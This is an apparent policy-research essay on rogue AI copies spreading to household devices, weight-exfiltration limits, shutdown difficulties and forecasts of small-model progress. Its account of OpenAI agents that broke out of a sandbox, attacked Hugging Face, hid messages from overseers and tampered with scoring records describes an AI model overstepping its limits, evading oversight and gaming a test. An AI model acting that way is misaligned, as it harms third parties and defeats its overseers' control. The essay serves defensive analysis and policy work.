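Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. According to Huxiu, they found that the best Epoch Capabilities Index scores among open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters had risen by about 13.7 points a year, and they extended that trend until it reached GLM-5.2's level. They call the result a rough estimate, and it holds only if small models keep improving at their past rate.

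That rate is almost the same as the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for frontier models, so the forecast only requires small models to stay the same distance behind the frontier for a few more months.

The weaker assumption is that a small model with GLM-5.2's general score would also match its skill at replication. By August 2026, Qwen 3.8 27B had come within a point of GLM-5.2 on another general measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If such scores were a reliable guide, a small model should have been close to passing Anthropic's test before the results came out. Yet in October, Zhou and Freeman still described models of this size as struggling with the complete process. Either small models' general scores have improved faster than their skill at replication, or the newest small models had not yet been tested. Repeating the test with Qwen 3.8 27B would be more informative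 than extending any trend line.

Some evidence suggests the forecast will be roughly right. In Palisade's test, the older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never copied itself, while its successor did so in 13% of runs. Guan and colleagues got a model on one graphics processor to spread through most of a network by giving it better software and information. Small models can already do many of the steps separately, so a modest improvement in reliability would make them finish the whole sequence much more often. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of four steps finishes all four 41% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% increases the figure to 81%.

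A small model will probably complete the eight-machine test during 2027, if one cannot do so already with purpose-built software. It would still need a host that can run it at a useful speed. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on a good gaming computer, but it would have to be split among several TV boxes. No model in a published test has found such boxes, taken them over, divided itself among them and continued from there.

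### Copying a small model and copying a frontier model

In every 2026 test of self-replication, the model copied was an open-weight model small enough to run on one or two accelerators. The danger these tests reveal is a population of middling models that nobody can easily remove, each only as capable as the original.

A single copy of a frontier model with 5 trillion parameters would take about 2,900 household devices to run, if it needed as many per parameter as Gemma 4 did in Anthropic's experiment. It would also be extremely slow. The Gemma model uses about 4 billion parameters for each token, while a frontier model that uses 3% of its parameters would need about 150 billion. Because the devices work one after another, each token would take at least a minute and a half, and a million tokens would take about three years. Passing data among thousands of devices would add to that time.

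Moving the weights between homes would be another obstacle. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending a 27-billion-parameter model (13.5 GB) takes an hour and a half. Sending the frontier model (2,500 GB) takes eleven and a half days if nothing interrupts the upload. Copies of the frontier model would therefore have to survive for weeks just to keep their number steady.

A frontier model could take part in an outbreak without being copied, by directing small models on other people's devices as GLM-5.2 did from its server. It could plan for the small models much more capably than they could themselves, and Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that it would also be far better at breaking into devices and installing further copies. But the frontier model would still run in a data centre. If its operator noticed and cut the connection, the devices would have only the small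 models already on them.

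## Keeping weights inside data centres and shutting down copies outside

A company can switch off a frontier model only while it controls the machines that run it. The model's size helps, because 2,500 GB of weights are slow to move and hard to hide. Copies running on private devices are much harder to stop. Defenders have cut off millions of infected computers and TV boxes from the criminals who controlled them, but many of the devices stayed infected for years.

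### Getting the weights out

The time it takes to steal a model over a network follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

seconds = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ megabits per second

At 100 megabits a second, transferring a model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes about 2.3 days, while transferring a 16 GB model takes about 21 minutes.

| Speed of the connection | 2,500 GB | 16 GB |
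|---|---|---|
| 10,000 megabits a second | 33 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.3 days | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 231 days | 1.5 days |

Data centres have very fast connections, so a model's size protects its weights only if the company limits how quickly data can leave. A security team that needs a day to react would be far too late at full connection speed, but would have enough time under a suitable limit. The same limit does little for a small model, because its weights take less time to transfer.

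Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company restricts the flow of data out of the computers that hold its weights and requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and other attackers who do not work for a state. OpenAI has been tightening its limits since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research computers to a short list of approved destinations, and it monitors the approved connections for unusually large transfers.

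A stricter rule would limit the total amount of data that ever leaves. If that total stayed below the size of the weights, even an attacker who fully controlled the servers could not send the whole model out. But the company also has to send customers the model's answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, guesses that a company's best model writes roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, that would be about 20,000 GB of plain text, eight times the size of the weights.

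The essay proposes keeping a weaker model on both sides of the barrier. This model predicts most of what the stronger one will write, so the company needs to send only the corrections. In the optimistic case, these take 0.1 bits per token, for a total of about 63 GB, a fortieth of the size of the weights. The author, who is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to enter the building in person, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful extra defence. The essay predates GPT-5, and agents now write far more than chatbots did, though much of that text can stay inside the data centre. An intruder could also use the model without removing it.

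According to research, thieves can weaken all of these limits by compressing the weights before sending them. Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, since anyone can download it legally. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a 1,500 GB download.

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated that in May 2025 most of the laboratories were only just reaching the level needed to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and that none was safe from a state that made it a top target. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on the highest level of protection, thinks that no containment could hold a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that good containment would give people time to find a better solution.

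### Two kinds of shutdown

A copy in a data centre depends on several companies, any one of which may be able to stop it, whereas copies on private devices depend on thousands of owners who do not know they are hosting them.

| Step | One copy in a data centre | Copies on thousands of private devices |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Check customers and accelerator use at a limited number of sites | Infer infections from internet traffic, then trace each address to a household |
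| End the program | The operator or the cloud company stops the job and locks the weights | Each owner resets the device, or its maker sends an update |
| Block its traffic | One company changes the rules at one site | Hundreds of internet providers have to act |
| Cut the power | Possible for one building, unless backup generators take over | Each owner pulls the plug |
| Get legal authority | Usually in one country | In every country with infected devices |

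Shutting down the copies in the first column is harder than it looks. Colgan and colleagues found that US officials would probably need a court order against an unwilling owner. If a copy is on servers rented under a false name, someone has to find it first. But even in the worst case, somebody can identify a building and a company responsible for it.

### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented shutdown of agents that had escaped their sandbox. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in its own research environment. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared server called Artifactory. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*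 (2026), about 1,200 agents also used the server as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Outside OpenAI, the agents worked through small programs and other people's accounts. On Hugging Face's servers they installed a script that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. They also took over an application that required no login, hosted on a rented cloud server, and relayed traffic through it. They took passwords and access keys, some private data and four private code repositories. A script like this cannot plan, so this kind of attack ends when somebody stops the models that direct it.

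OpenAI's and METR's accounts give the following sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff trace an alert to the agents' misuse of the server but let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After the server crashes, OpenAI rebuilds it and blocks the flaws it knows about |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents control parts of Hugging Face's systems |
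| 12 July | Many agents' runs end at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack; it stops the test and blocks outgoing traffic |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work with this family of models has stopped and that its weights are locked |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it |
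| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version, found after the others |

The victim ended the attack a week before OpenAI, the model's operator, knew that it was responsible. OpenAI then needed nine days to shut down the last version of the model, although it owned or rented all the machines and nobody opposed it. The shutdown was difficult partly because ending an agent does not disable the keys it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had stored on the server, and used them to make themselves administrators again.

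These agents were trying to cheat on a test. METR found that they tampered with their own records to fool the automatic scorer, and that in the cases it examined they never reasoned about deceiving people. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how hard it would be to stop agents that were trying to keep running. The shutdown is consistent with METR's judgement that the agents of early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment highly robust.

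OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of any worrying behaviour. If they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI's systems raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to be stopped.

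### Clearing infected devices

Criminals have long run programs on other people's devices without permission, so there is a good record of how hard they are to remove. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that take commands from an attacker. Three large ones infected roughly the kinds of device that a rogue copy might use:

| Botnet | Devices | What defenders did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
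| Conficker, on Windows computers, from 2008 | 9 to 15 million, by estimates from January 2009 | Took over the web addresses it used for instructions | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
| Mirai, on cameras and routers, from 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Identified and prosecuted its authors | Variants of its code, still spreading in 2025 |
| BadBox 2.0, mainly on cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, 2025 | Over 1 million in March 2025; over 10 million in a Google lawsuit that July | Took over some of its web addresses, blocked its apps, sued its operators | Software installed before sale, which a reset may not remove |

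The Conficker worm checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, calculating them from the date. Microsoft and dozens of other organisations worked out the addresses in advance and registered them first. When a new version began to generate 50,000 addresses a day, they persuaded the managers of more than 100 national and other internet domains to help. The botnet's owners could no longer use it, but the computers were still infected. The number of infected computers fell from between 9 and 15 million to 1 million in six years, halving about every 1.5 to 1.9 years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect on the rate of decline.

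Mirai got into devices by trying about 60 common factory passwords. It ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But as long as the password stayed the same, another infected device could infect it again within minutes. The FBI identified the three men who wrote Mirai, and they pleaded guilty in December 2017. By then they had published the code, and others were using it.

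Devices in the BadBox network were often already infected when people bought them. Investigators disrupted an earlier version of the network in 2023, and German authorities cut 30,000 devices off from it in December 2024. A few months later, the security firm Human Security reported a much larger second version. Researchers then took over some of its web addresses, which separated about 500,000 devices from their controllers. The FBI advised owners to disconnect suspicious devices from their home networks.

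Defenders were far better at cutting devices off from a controller than at cleaning them. Cutting off the controller would not stop an AI copy that runs its whole model on a gaming computer, because the model is the controller. Taking over a web address would still work against the weaker arrangements in the tests of self-copying models, in which cheap devices depended on a model running on another machine.

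Police can sometimes make malware delete itself. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. French investigators had gained control of a server that could send commands to PlugX, which had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI needed court warrants, which covered only computers in the United States. Nobody would deliberately build such a command into a rogue copy of a model, and a model that can change its own software could remove it.

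### How visible a copy would be

A rogue copy of a model would be easier to detect than ordinary malware in some ways. The Mirai malware was a tiny program, whereas a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which is hard to overlook on a small device. Running the model keeps the graphics card busy, uses electricity and heats the room. The weights are also the same in every unmodified copy, so security software could recognise the file.

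However, each of these signs is weaker in a home than in a data centre. Popular games are often several times larger than 13.5 GB, so a model download looks like a game update to an internet provider. Many people will have the same open-weight model on their computers for legitimate reasons, so having the file proves nothing. A copy that changes the precision of its weights, or trains them slightly further, no longer matches a list of known files. If a 13 GB model is split among 15 TV boxes, each stores less than 1 GB, and the provider cannot see the constant traffic between them because it stays on the home network.

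A program that can adapt is also harder to lock out. Conficker's opponents succeeded because its list of addresses followed a fixed rule. OpenAI's agents invented new channels whenever they needed them, so blocking one would have left the others open. After OpenAI rebuilt its server, the agents passed messages in folder names. They had a public screenshot service load pages, then read the answers from the images. They also encrypted a stolen file, cut it into five parts and stored the parts in a public dataset.

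Hugging Face did notice the attack quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several signals that looked minor separately. Staff then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Households don't have security staff who could do the same for an infected oven.

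Even good detection may not reveal whose model it is. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and the two companies compared findings. Establishing who was behind an attack also emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who is responsible is harder with an open-weight model, since anyone could have started it.

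### Emergency measures with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considered a much worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and the United States has to act immediately and alone. Vermeer set aside local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and examined three that could reach the whole world.

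The most destructive way to shut down copies outside data centres is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can create damaging voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. But the pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. It is impossible to know how much equipment would fail without trying. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people would need for their own defence, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

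Shutting down the internet would prevent copies from spreading and coordinating. One method is to stop the root servers, at the top of the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Most translations would fail after about a day, but a rogue AI could avoid needing the servers by storing the numbers. A second, more thorough method is for the large networks that carry most of the world's traffic to stop announcing their routes, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. A third is to disconnect cables, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic.

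All of these methods would also disrupt payments, industrial plants, traffic control and public safety. They would not remove any existing copies, and people would have to organise that removal without the internet. A copy split across the devices in one household might keep running at the same speed.

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would enter infected machines and delete the rogue copies. These tools would do less damage than the other two options, but nobody has built them, and they could get out of control themselves. The restraints that keep a hunter obedient might also make it too weak to beat the rogue AI. But its operators could give it whole data centres to run in, while the rogue copies would have to scavenge for hardware.

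Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, is a small precedent for a program that hunts down copies outside data centres. It broke into Windows computers, deleted an earlier worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic that it slowed or blocked many networks. A modern version could be more careful, but it would still change millions of private computers without asking their owners.

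Vermeer concluded that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and joint planning before a crisis matter more. The first two options would almost certainly do more harm than the copies themselves if those copies were middling models spread across household devices.

### Policies if size stops protecting

The least controversial policy is to make household devices harder to break into. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessable default passwords on smart devices, which would have blocked Mirai's original method. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main rules apply from December 2027, requires makers to fix security flaws for as long as the product is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. These rules are worth having even if no model ever copies itself, because human criminals use the same flaws.

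The main objection to security rules for devices is that they work slowly. If people keep a device for ten years, only about 40% of those in use in December 2031 will date from after the EU rules took effect. The rules also miss the worst devices, such as cheap boxes that sellers ship directly from abroad with malware already installed. Compliance costs are hard on small manufacturers and makers of free software. A maker that can update all its devices remotely also has a way into every home that has one, which a government or a thief might use too. Owners would be right to object if a security rule became a reason to lock their devices against software of their own choice.

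A second policy would require developers to test a model before they publish its weights. The tests would cover hacking, self-copying and help with biological weapons. Testers would first have to remove the model's safety training, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. The argument for this rule is that nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

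A test that covers only the model would miss capabilities that people add afterwards. The worm that spread through most of a 33-machine network got much of its ability from software that its makers had written around the model. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so a national rule would stop few of them unless the Chinese government adopted a similar rule. Costly tests would also favour large companies over universities and small laboratories.

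It is also hard to say which test result should prevent a model's publication. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete Anthropic's eight-machine copying test, is also the one Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack. A regulator who had blocked GLM-5.2 because of its hacking skills would have denied Hugging Face that tool. The case is stronger for delaying publication while developers give software makers and security teams early access to a capable model.

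The third policy, defence with stronger models, means using the best models to find and repair flaws first. It does not require anyone to hold back a model. OpenAI plans to do this continuously on its own systems, using its own agents. Frontier models' lead over home models is most useful for this policy, provided that the repairs reach people's devices.

Defenders often do not benefit from strong models. A strong model can write a repair in minutes for a TV box whose maker no longer exists, but no one will install it. Hugging Face's experience also suggests that defenders can be locked out of the best models when they need them, because a provider's safeguards cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines. Providers could instead approve trusted defenders in advance, which would help large organisations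 more than small ones. A defensive agent also needs wide access to private systems, and the owners of those systems have reason to hesitate before giving it, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on some of the strongest models of the time.

The most far-reaching proposals control the hardware. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft of an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of accelerators with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI methods, which could make models smaller.

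Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory, about half of what a model with 5 trillion parameters needs at 4 bits. The limit would therefore keep frontier models of that size off unmonitored data-centre hardware. But the limit is on computing power, and whether a model fits depends on memory. Five Apple computers with 512 GB each could just hold the same weights, with a small fraction of the computing power of 16 H100s. They would run the model slowly, but that is enough for some crimes. The limit is also far too high to affect a small model on a gaming card. The agreement could only prevent better small models from appearing, and it could not recall those that people already have.

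One objection to the agreement is that it may not be achievable, because rival governments would have to admit each other's inspectors and any country that stayed outside could gain from doing so. Another is that the limits would hold back useful work, including research that might make models safer or cheaper to run. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, but they are much too great for someone who mainly fears worms and fraud.

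Closing the gap at the bottom would mean monitoring gaming cards and home computers. A chip could report what it runs, or block models that lack an approved signature. Either would let a company or a government see what people do on their own machines, and attackers would have a strong reason to bypass it. It would also remove much of the benefit of local AI. Local models let clinics process patients' records, and journalists process sources' documents, without sending them to anyone. They also work offline, and no provider can withdraw them or raise their price. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own servers, neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave its systems.

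## A five-year calculation from 2026 to 2031

The time people have to prepare depends on when home hardware can run a model as capable as today's best. At moderate rates of progress, a top gaming card will be able to do so around the summer of 2030, and an average home computer in the spring of 2031. Most published forecasts give dates one to three years earlier, largely because they rely on test scores. In 2031, home hardware will probably be further from running the best model of the day than it is now.

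### The sum

The gap between a model and a device is easiest to handle in doublings:

gap in doublings = log₂(memory the model needs now ÷ memory of the device)

A model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 2,500 GB of memory. For a gaming card with 32 GB, the gap is log₂(2,500 ÷ 32), or 6.3 doublings. Doubling the card's memory six times would give 2,048 GB, slightly less than the model needs. The gap shrinks by one doubling each time the memory of new cards doubles or developers halve the model size needed for the same ability. It closes when the doublings and halvings add up to 6.3.

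If memory doubled every two years from today, better hardware alone would close the gap in 12.6 years. That is optimistic, because the memory on top gaming cards has doubled only every four years and memory is now scarce. If the memory on these cards stays flat for two years and then doubles every four, the 6.3 doublings needed would take 2 + 4 × 6.3, or about 27 years.

Shrinking models shorten the wait far more. On the slow hardware path, memory adds a quarter of a doubling a year after the first two years, so

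years = (gap in doublings + 0.5) ÷ (halvings per year + 0.25)

The 0.5 accounts for the two years without growth. If the answer is less than two years, hardware has contributed nothing, and the wait is the gap divided by the halvings per year.

The table gives the wait in years at three illustrative rates of shrinking. The fastest, a halving every 3.5 months, is the pace of the Densing Law.

| Device | Gap in doublings | Hardware alone, doubling every 2 years | Hardware alone, slow path | Slow path, size halves every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3.5 months |
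|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB laptop | 7.3 | 14.6 | 31 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 32 GB gaming card | 6.3 | 12.6 | 27 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 128 GB desktop | 4.3 | 8.6 | 19 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The faster models shrink, the less it matters which device a person owns. If hardware improved slowly and models did not shrink, the laptop would reach today's level 12 years after the desktop, but if models shrank at the pace of the Densing Law, the gap would be about ten months.

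### Dates at more likely rates

The middle estimates are that the model size needed for a given skill shrinks threefold a year, halving every 7.6 months, and that memory in home computers grows by 8% a year. The memory figure is for the average home computer, so it is only approximate for gaming cards and desktops.

| Rates | Size needed for a skill | Memory | 16 GB laptop | 32 GB gaming card | 128 GB desktop |
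|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Shrinks 2-fold a year | No growth | Spring 2034 | Spring 2033 | Spring 2031 |
| Middle | Shrinks 3-fold a year | Grows 8% a year | Spring 2031 | Summer 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Fast | Shrinks 10-fold a year for two years, then 3-fold | Grows 25% a year | End of 2028 | Summer 2028 | Early 2028 |

At the middle rates, all three devices reach today's level before December 2031. At the slow rates, only the desktop does.

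These dates are slightly early because the calculation assumes the model's weights can use all of the device's memory. Reserving a quarter of a gaming card's memory for working memory adds about three months at the middle rates. A laptop also has to run its operating system and other programs. If only half of its memory is free, the date moves back seven months, to late 2031.

### A larger starting size, or a limit to shrinking

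If frontier models have 10 trillion parameters instead of 5 trillion, every gap grows by one doubling. The gaming card then takes as long as the laptop does in the first table. This adds ten months if models halve in size every year, and about three months at the pace of the Densing Law. Ten trillion is well within Li's range for GPT-5.5. A threefold error in either direction would move the middle dates by about 11 months.

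A slowdown in how fast the size needed shrinks could matter more. If that size halved every six months for two years and then only every two years, the gaming card would take five years instead of three.

A hard limit on how far the model can shrink would matter even more, and the most plausible one is the space that facts take up. Suppose that 1% of the frontier model's parameters hold facts that an ability requires and that the model cannot look up. These 50 billion parameters take up 25 GB and never shrink. If the rest halves every six months, the model fits on a gaming card after 3.6 years instead of 3.0 on the slow hardware path. But if the share is 5%, the facts alone take up 125 GB. It would then be about ten years before a gaming card could hold them, however fast the rest shrank, while a 128 GB desktop could run the whole model in about three years.

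Nobody knows this share, and it must differ between abilities. Li found that among open-weight models of the same size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA-Diamond, about 0.6 on the broader MMLU, and 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests only factual recall. Finding flaws in published code is probably closer to GPQA-Diamond, while fixing a failing laboratory procedure may draw more on stored knowledge.

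### A check against the recent past

The middle rate, threefold a year, would have underestimated how fast the model size needed for a given test score fell in 2025 and 2026. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on a top gaming card, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Epoch Capabilities Index 12 to 13 months after Gemini's release. Li estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.9 to 9.6 trillion. The central estimate implies that the size needed for that score fell 86-fold, halving every two months. At threefold a year, that drop would have taken four years. Even the bottom of Li's range implies a halving time of less than three months.

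Part of this speed is real but may not last. Developers do not make a new frontier model as small as it could be for its score, so the first year of shrinking removes excess size that later years cannot remove again.

Part of it comes from what the index leaves out. On Li's questions about obscure facts, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, while a typical model with 35 billion parameters would score about 49% on the same trend.

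If home models keep trailing by 10 to 16 months on tests, a model running on a gaming card will match the scores of today's best models between October 2027 and April 2028. The later date of summer 2030 applies to long, unsupervised work, which depends on reliability and broad knowledge. Nobody has tracked how fast the model size needed for such work is falling, and the actual date may well be a year or two earlier. The slow rates are harder to reconcile with the record, unless test scores are a very poor measure of what small models can do.

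### The best model of the day

Frontier developers benefit from the same improvements, so for the best model of the day, what matters is whether frontier models grow faster than home memory:

gap in 2031 = gap now × (yearly growth of frontier models ÷ yearly growth of memory)⁵

For a top gaming card, starting from 78-fold, this gives:

| Growth of frontier models | Memory does not grow | Memory grows 8% a year | Memory grows 25% a year |
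|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78-fold | 53-fold | 26-fold |
| 1.4-fold a year | 420-fold | 286-fold | 138-fold |
| 2-fold a year | 2,500-fold | 1,700-fold | 820-fold |

The gap closes only if memory grows faster than frontier models do. In the most favourable case in the table, it closes in about 2046. At the middle rates, the gap almost quadruples by December 2031. That month's best model would take 4.8 years to fit on a gaming card, compared with 3.7 years for the best model of December 2026.

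Frontier models could also become smaller. If its memory grew 8% a year, a top gaming card would have 47 GB in 2031, enough for 94 billion parameters at 4 bits. The best model of the day would fit only if it were 53 times smaller than the assumed 5 trillion parameters. OpenAI's flagship may have shrunk ninefold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so large reductions are possible. But a company with data centres full of fast memory would have little reason to shrink its best model that much unless extra size had stopped improving performance.

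*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra scale brings diminishing returns. In its model, people with much less money and computing power may gain easy access to AI at the level of the frontier, so limits on total computing might not keep it from spreading. Frontier models have not shown diminishing returns so far, and their scores have risen faster since late 2024 than before. The argument is stronger for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as suggesting a recipe.

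### What forecasters expect

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, one of the more careful forecasts, Pateder predicted in June 2026 that a device with 16 GB of memory would run a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 by early 2029. The forecast extends the trend in open-weight models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and assumes no progress in hardware, so it does not depend on the memory shortage ending. Its main weakness is that it predicts equal test scores, and Pateder expects equal performance on real work 6 to 12 months later, in the second half of 2029 or early 2030.

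If Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, as Li estimates, it needs 1,750 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. For forecasts like this one to be right, that requirement would have to halve 6.8 times between June 2026 and early 2029, or once every 4.7 months, to fit on a 16 GB device.

In the post that Hesam shared, Yuchen Jin makes the bolder prediction that a gaming PC will run a model as capable as Fable 5 by the end of 2027. The prediction is based on two measurements of running speed, which do not show how fast the model size needed for a given ability is shrinking. If the model has to fit on a 32 GB graphics card, that size must halve every three months. But Jin's figure probably comes from a machine with about 225 GB of graphics and ordinary memory combined. On a PC like that, halving every six months would be enough, so the prediction is more plausible for a few well-equipped hobbyists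 than for ordinary gamers. Hesam went further and predicted that a Raspberry Pi, a tiny cheap computer, would run a Mythos-level model by 2027, but gave no method and may have been joking.

Osman (2026) set an easier target in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicting that a model as able as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Osman, whose company helps people run AI on their own machines, based the forecast on the Densing Law but allowed more time than the law requires. Qwen 3.8 27B already almost meets the target on one general index, but small models had not matched GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's self-copying test. Osman did not name a test for deciding whether a model is as able as GLM-5.2. He also cited Qwen 3.6 27B as beating a model from the same company with almost 15 times as many parameters, but the larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

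A blogger who writes as solresol expects a longer wait. The method, from July 2026, adds up a series of delays:

- 4 to 8 months from the frontier to open-weight models
- 10 to 20 more months to gaming cards
- about 12 more months to ordinary office computers

On this basis, solresol expects a Mythos-class model to run on a gaming card in 2028 or possibly 2029, and the equivalent of Fable 5 to run on office computers in late 2029. The first delay is based on measurements, but the other two are mostly judgement. The blogger admits to being "demonstrably terrible at forecasting", usually by underestimating the pace of progress.

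Epoch AI has published a lag of 6 to 12 months between frontier models and equally capable models that run on a gaming card, but no date. By that lag, a model matching Fable 5 would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. That range has begun, and no such model has appeared. In November, the best small models were still about 17 points behind Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

Prediction markets provide very little evidence. A play-money question, *Open "Nano Banana Pro"‑Level Model on a Gaming GPU by 2028?*, is about an image generator, and its 48% probability came from very few traders.

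Two extrapolations show how a trend line can mislead. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap between open and closed models and extended it to zero. On the predicted day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed model by Sebastian Raschka's count. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* predicts that the best model on a 128 GB laptop will score about 75 on the Intelligence Index by May 2027. But doubling every 10.7 months, the rate it claims, would give a score of 102, which is above the index's maximum of 100.

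Economics could also lengthen the wait. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, expects the leading American companies to draw clearly ahead because they can train their models on how customers use them for real work, which makers of downloadable models find harder. It also expects Chinese developers to have trouble raising money, possibly from late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Small models reach households only if somebody pays to train them and then gives them away. However, the newsletter adds that training a strong model costs little compared with running it for millions of customers, so some government or company would probably continue to do so. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its index between open and closed models since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

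| Forecast | Ability | Device | Date | Halving time it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, in a post shared by Hesam | Fable 5 | 32 GB gaming card | End of 2027 | 3 months |
| Jin, same post | Fable 5 | Gaming PC with 225 GB in total | End of 2027 | 6 months |
| Pateder | Fable 5 | 16 GB device | Early 2029 | 5 months |
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | 32 GB gaming card | Late 2027 | 5 months |
| solresol | Fable 5 | Office computer, assumed to have 16 GB | Late 2029 | 6 months |
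| Middle rates | Fable 5 | 16 GB laptop | Mid-2030 | 7.6 months |

The forecasts are for different devices, which makes them look further apart than they are. They all imply that the model size needed halves every three to six months. The middle rate is slower because it allows for the difference between tests and real work. With Pateder's own allowance for that difference, the two dates for a 16 GB device are less than a year apart.

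### If AI speeds up the research

None of these rates accounts for AI systems doing much more of the research themselves. If this doubled the pace of shrinking starting in December 2028, the gaming card would reach today's level in autumn 2029 instead of summer 2030. If the pace doubled immediately, the card would reach that level in late 2028. A later speed-up has less effect because most of the gap has already closed by then.

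Small models suit automated research because training one takes little compute. An AI system could test many recipes on the same accelerators that a single large training run would occupy. A stronger frontier model can also write better training text for a small one. But experiments still take time and accelerators, and research can't remove the limit on how many facts each parameter can hold. Faster research would not bring new memory factories into production by 2031 unless it also sped up construction.

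The companies with the strongest research models would benefit first from automated research, and they could keep the new methods secret or use them to improve their largest models. Home users would have to wait until somebody published a small model trained with those methods or on the stronger models' answers. Automated research could therefore bring today's abilities to home computers sooner while the best models moved further ahead.
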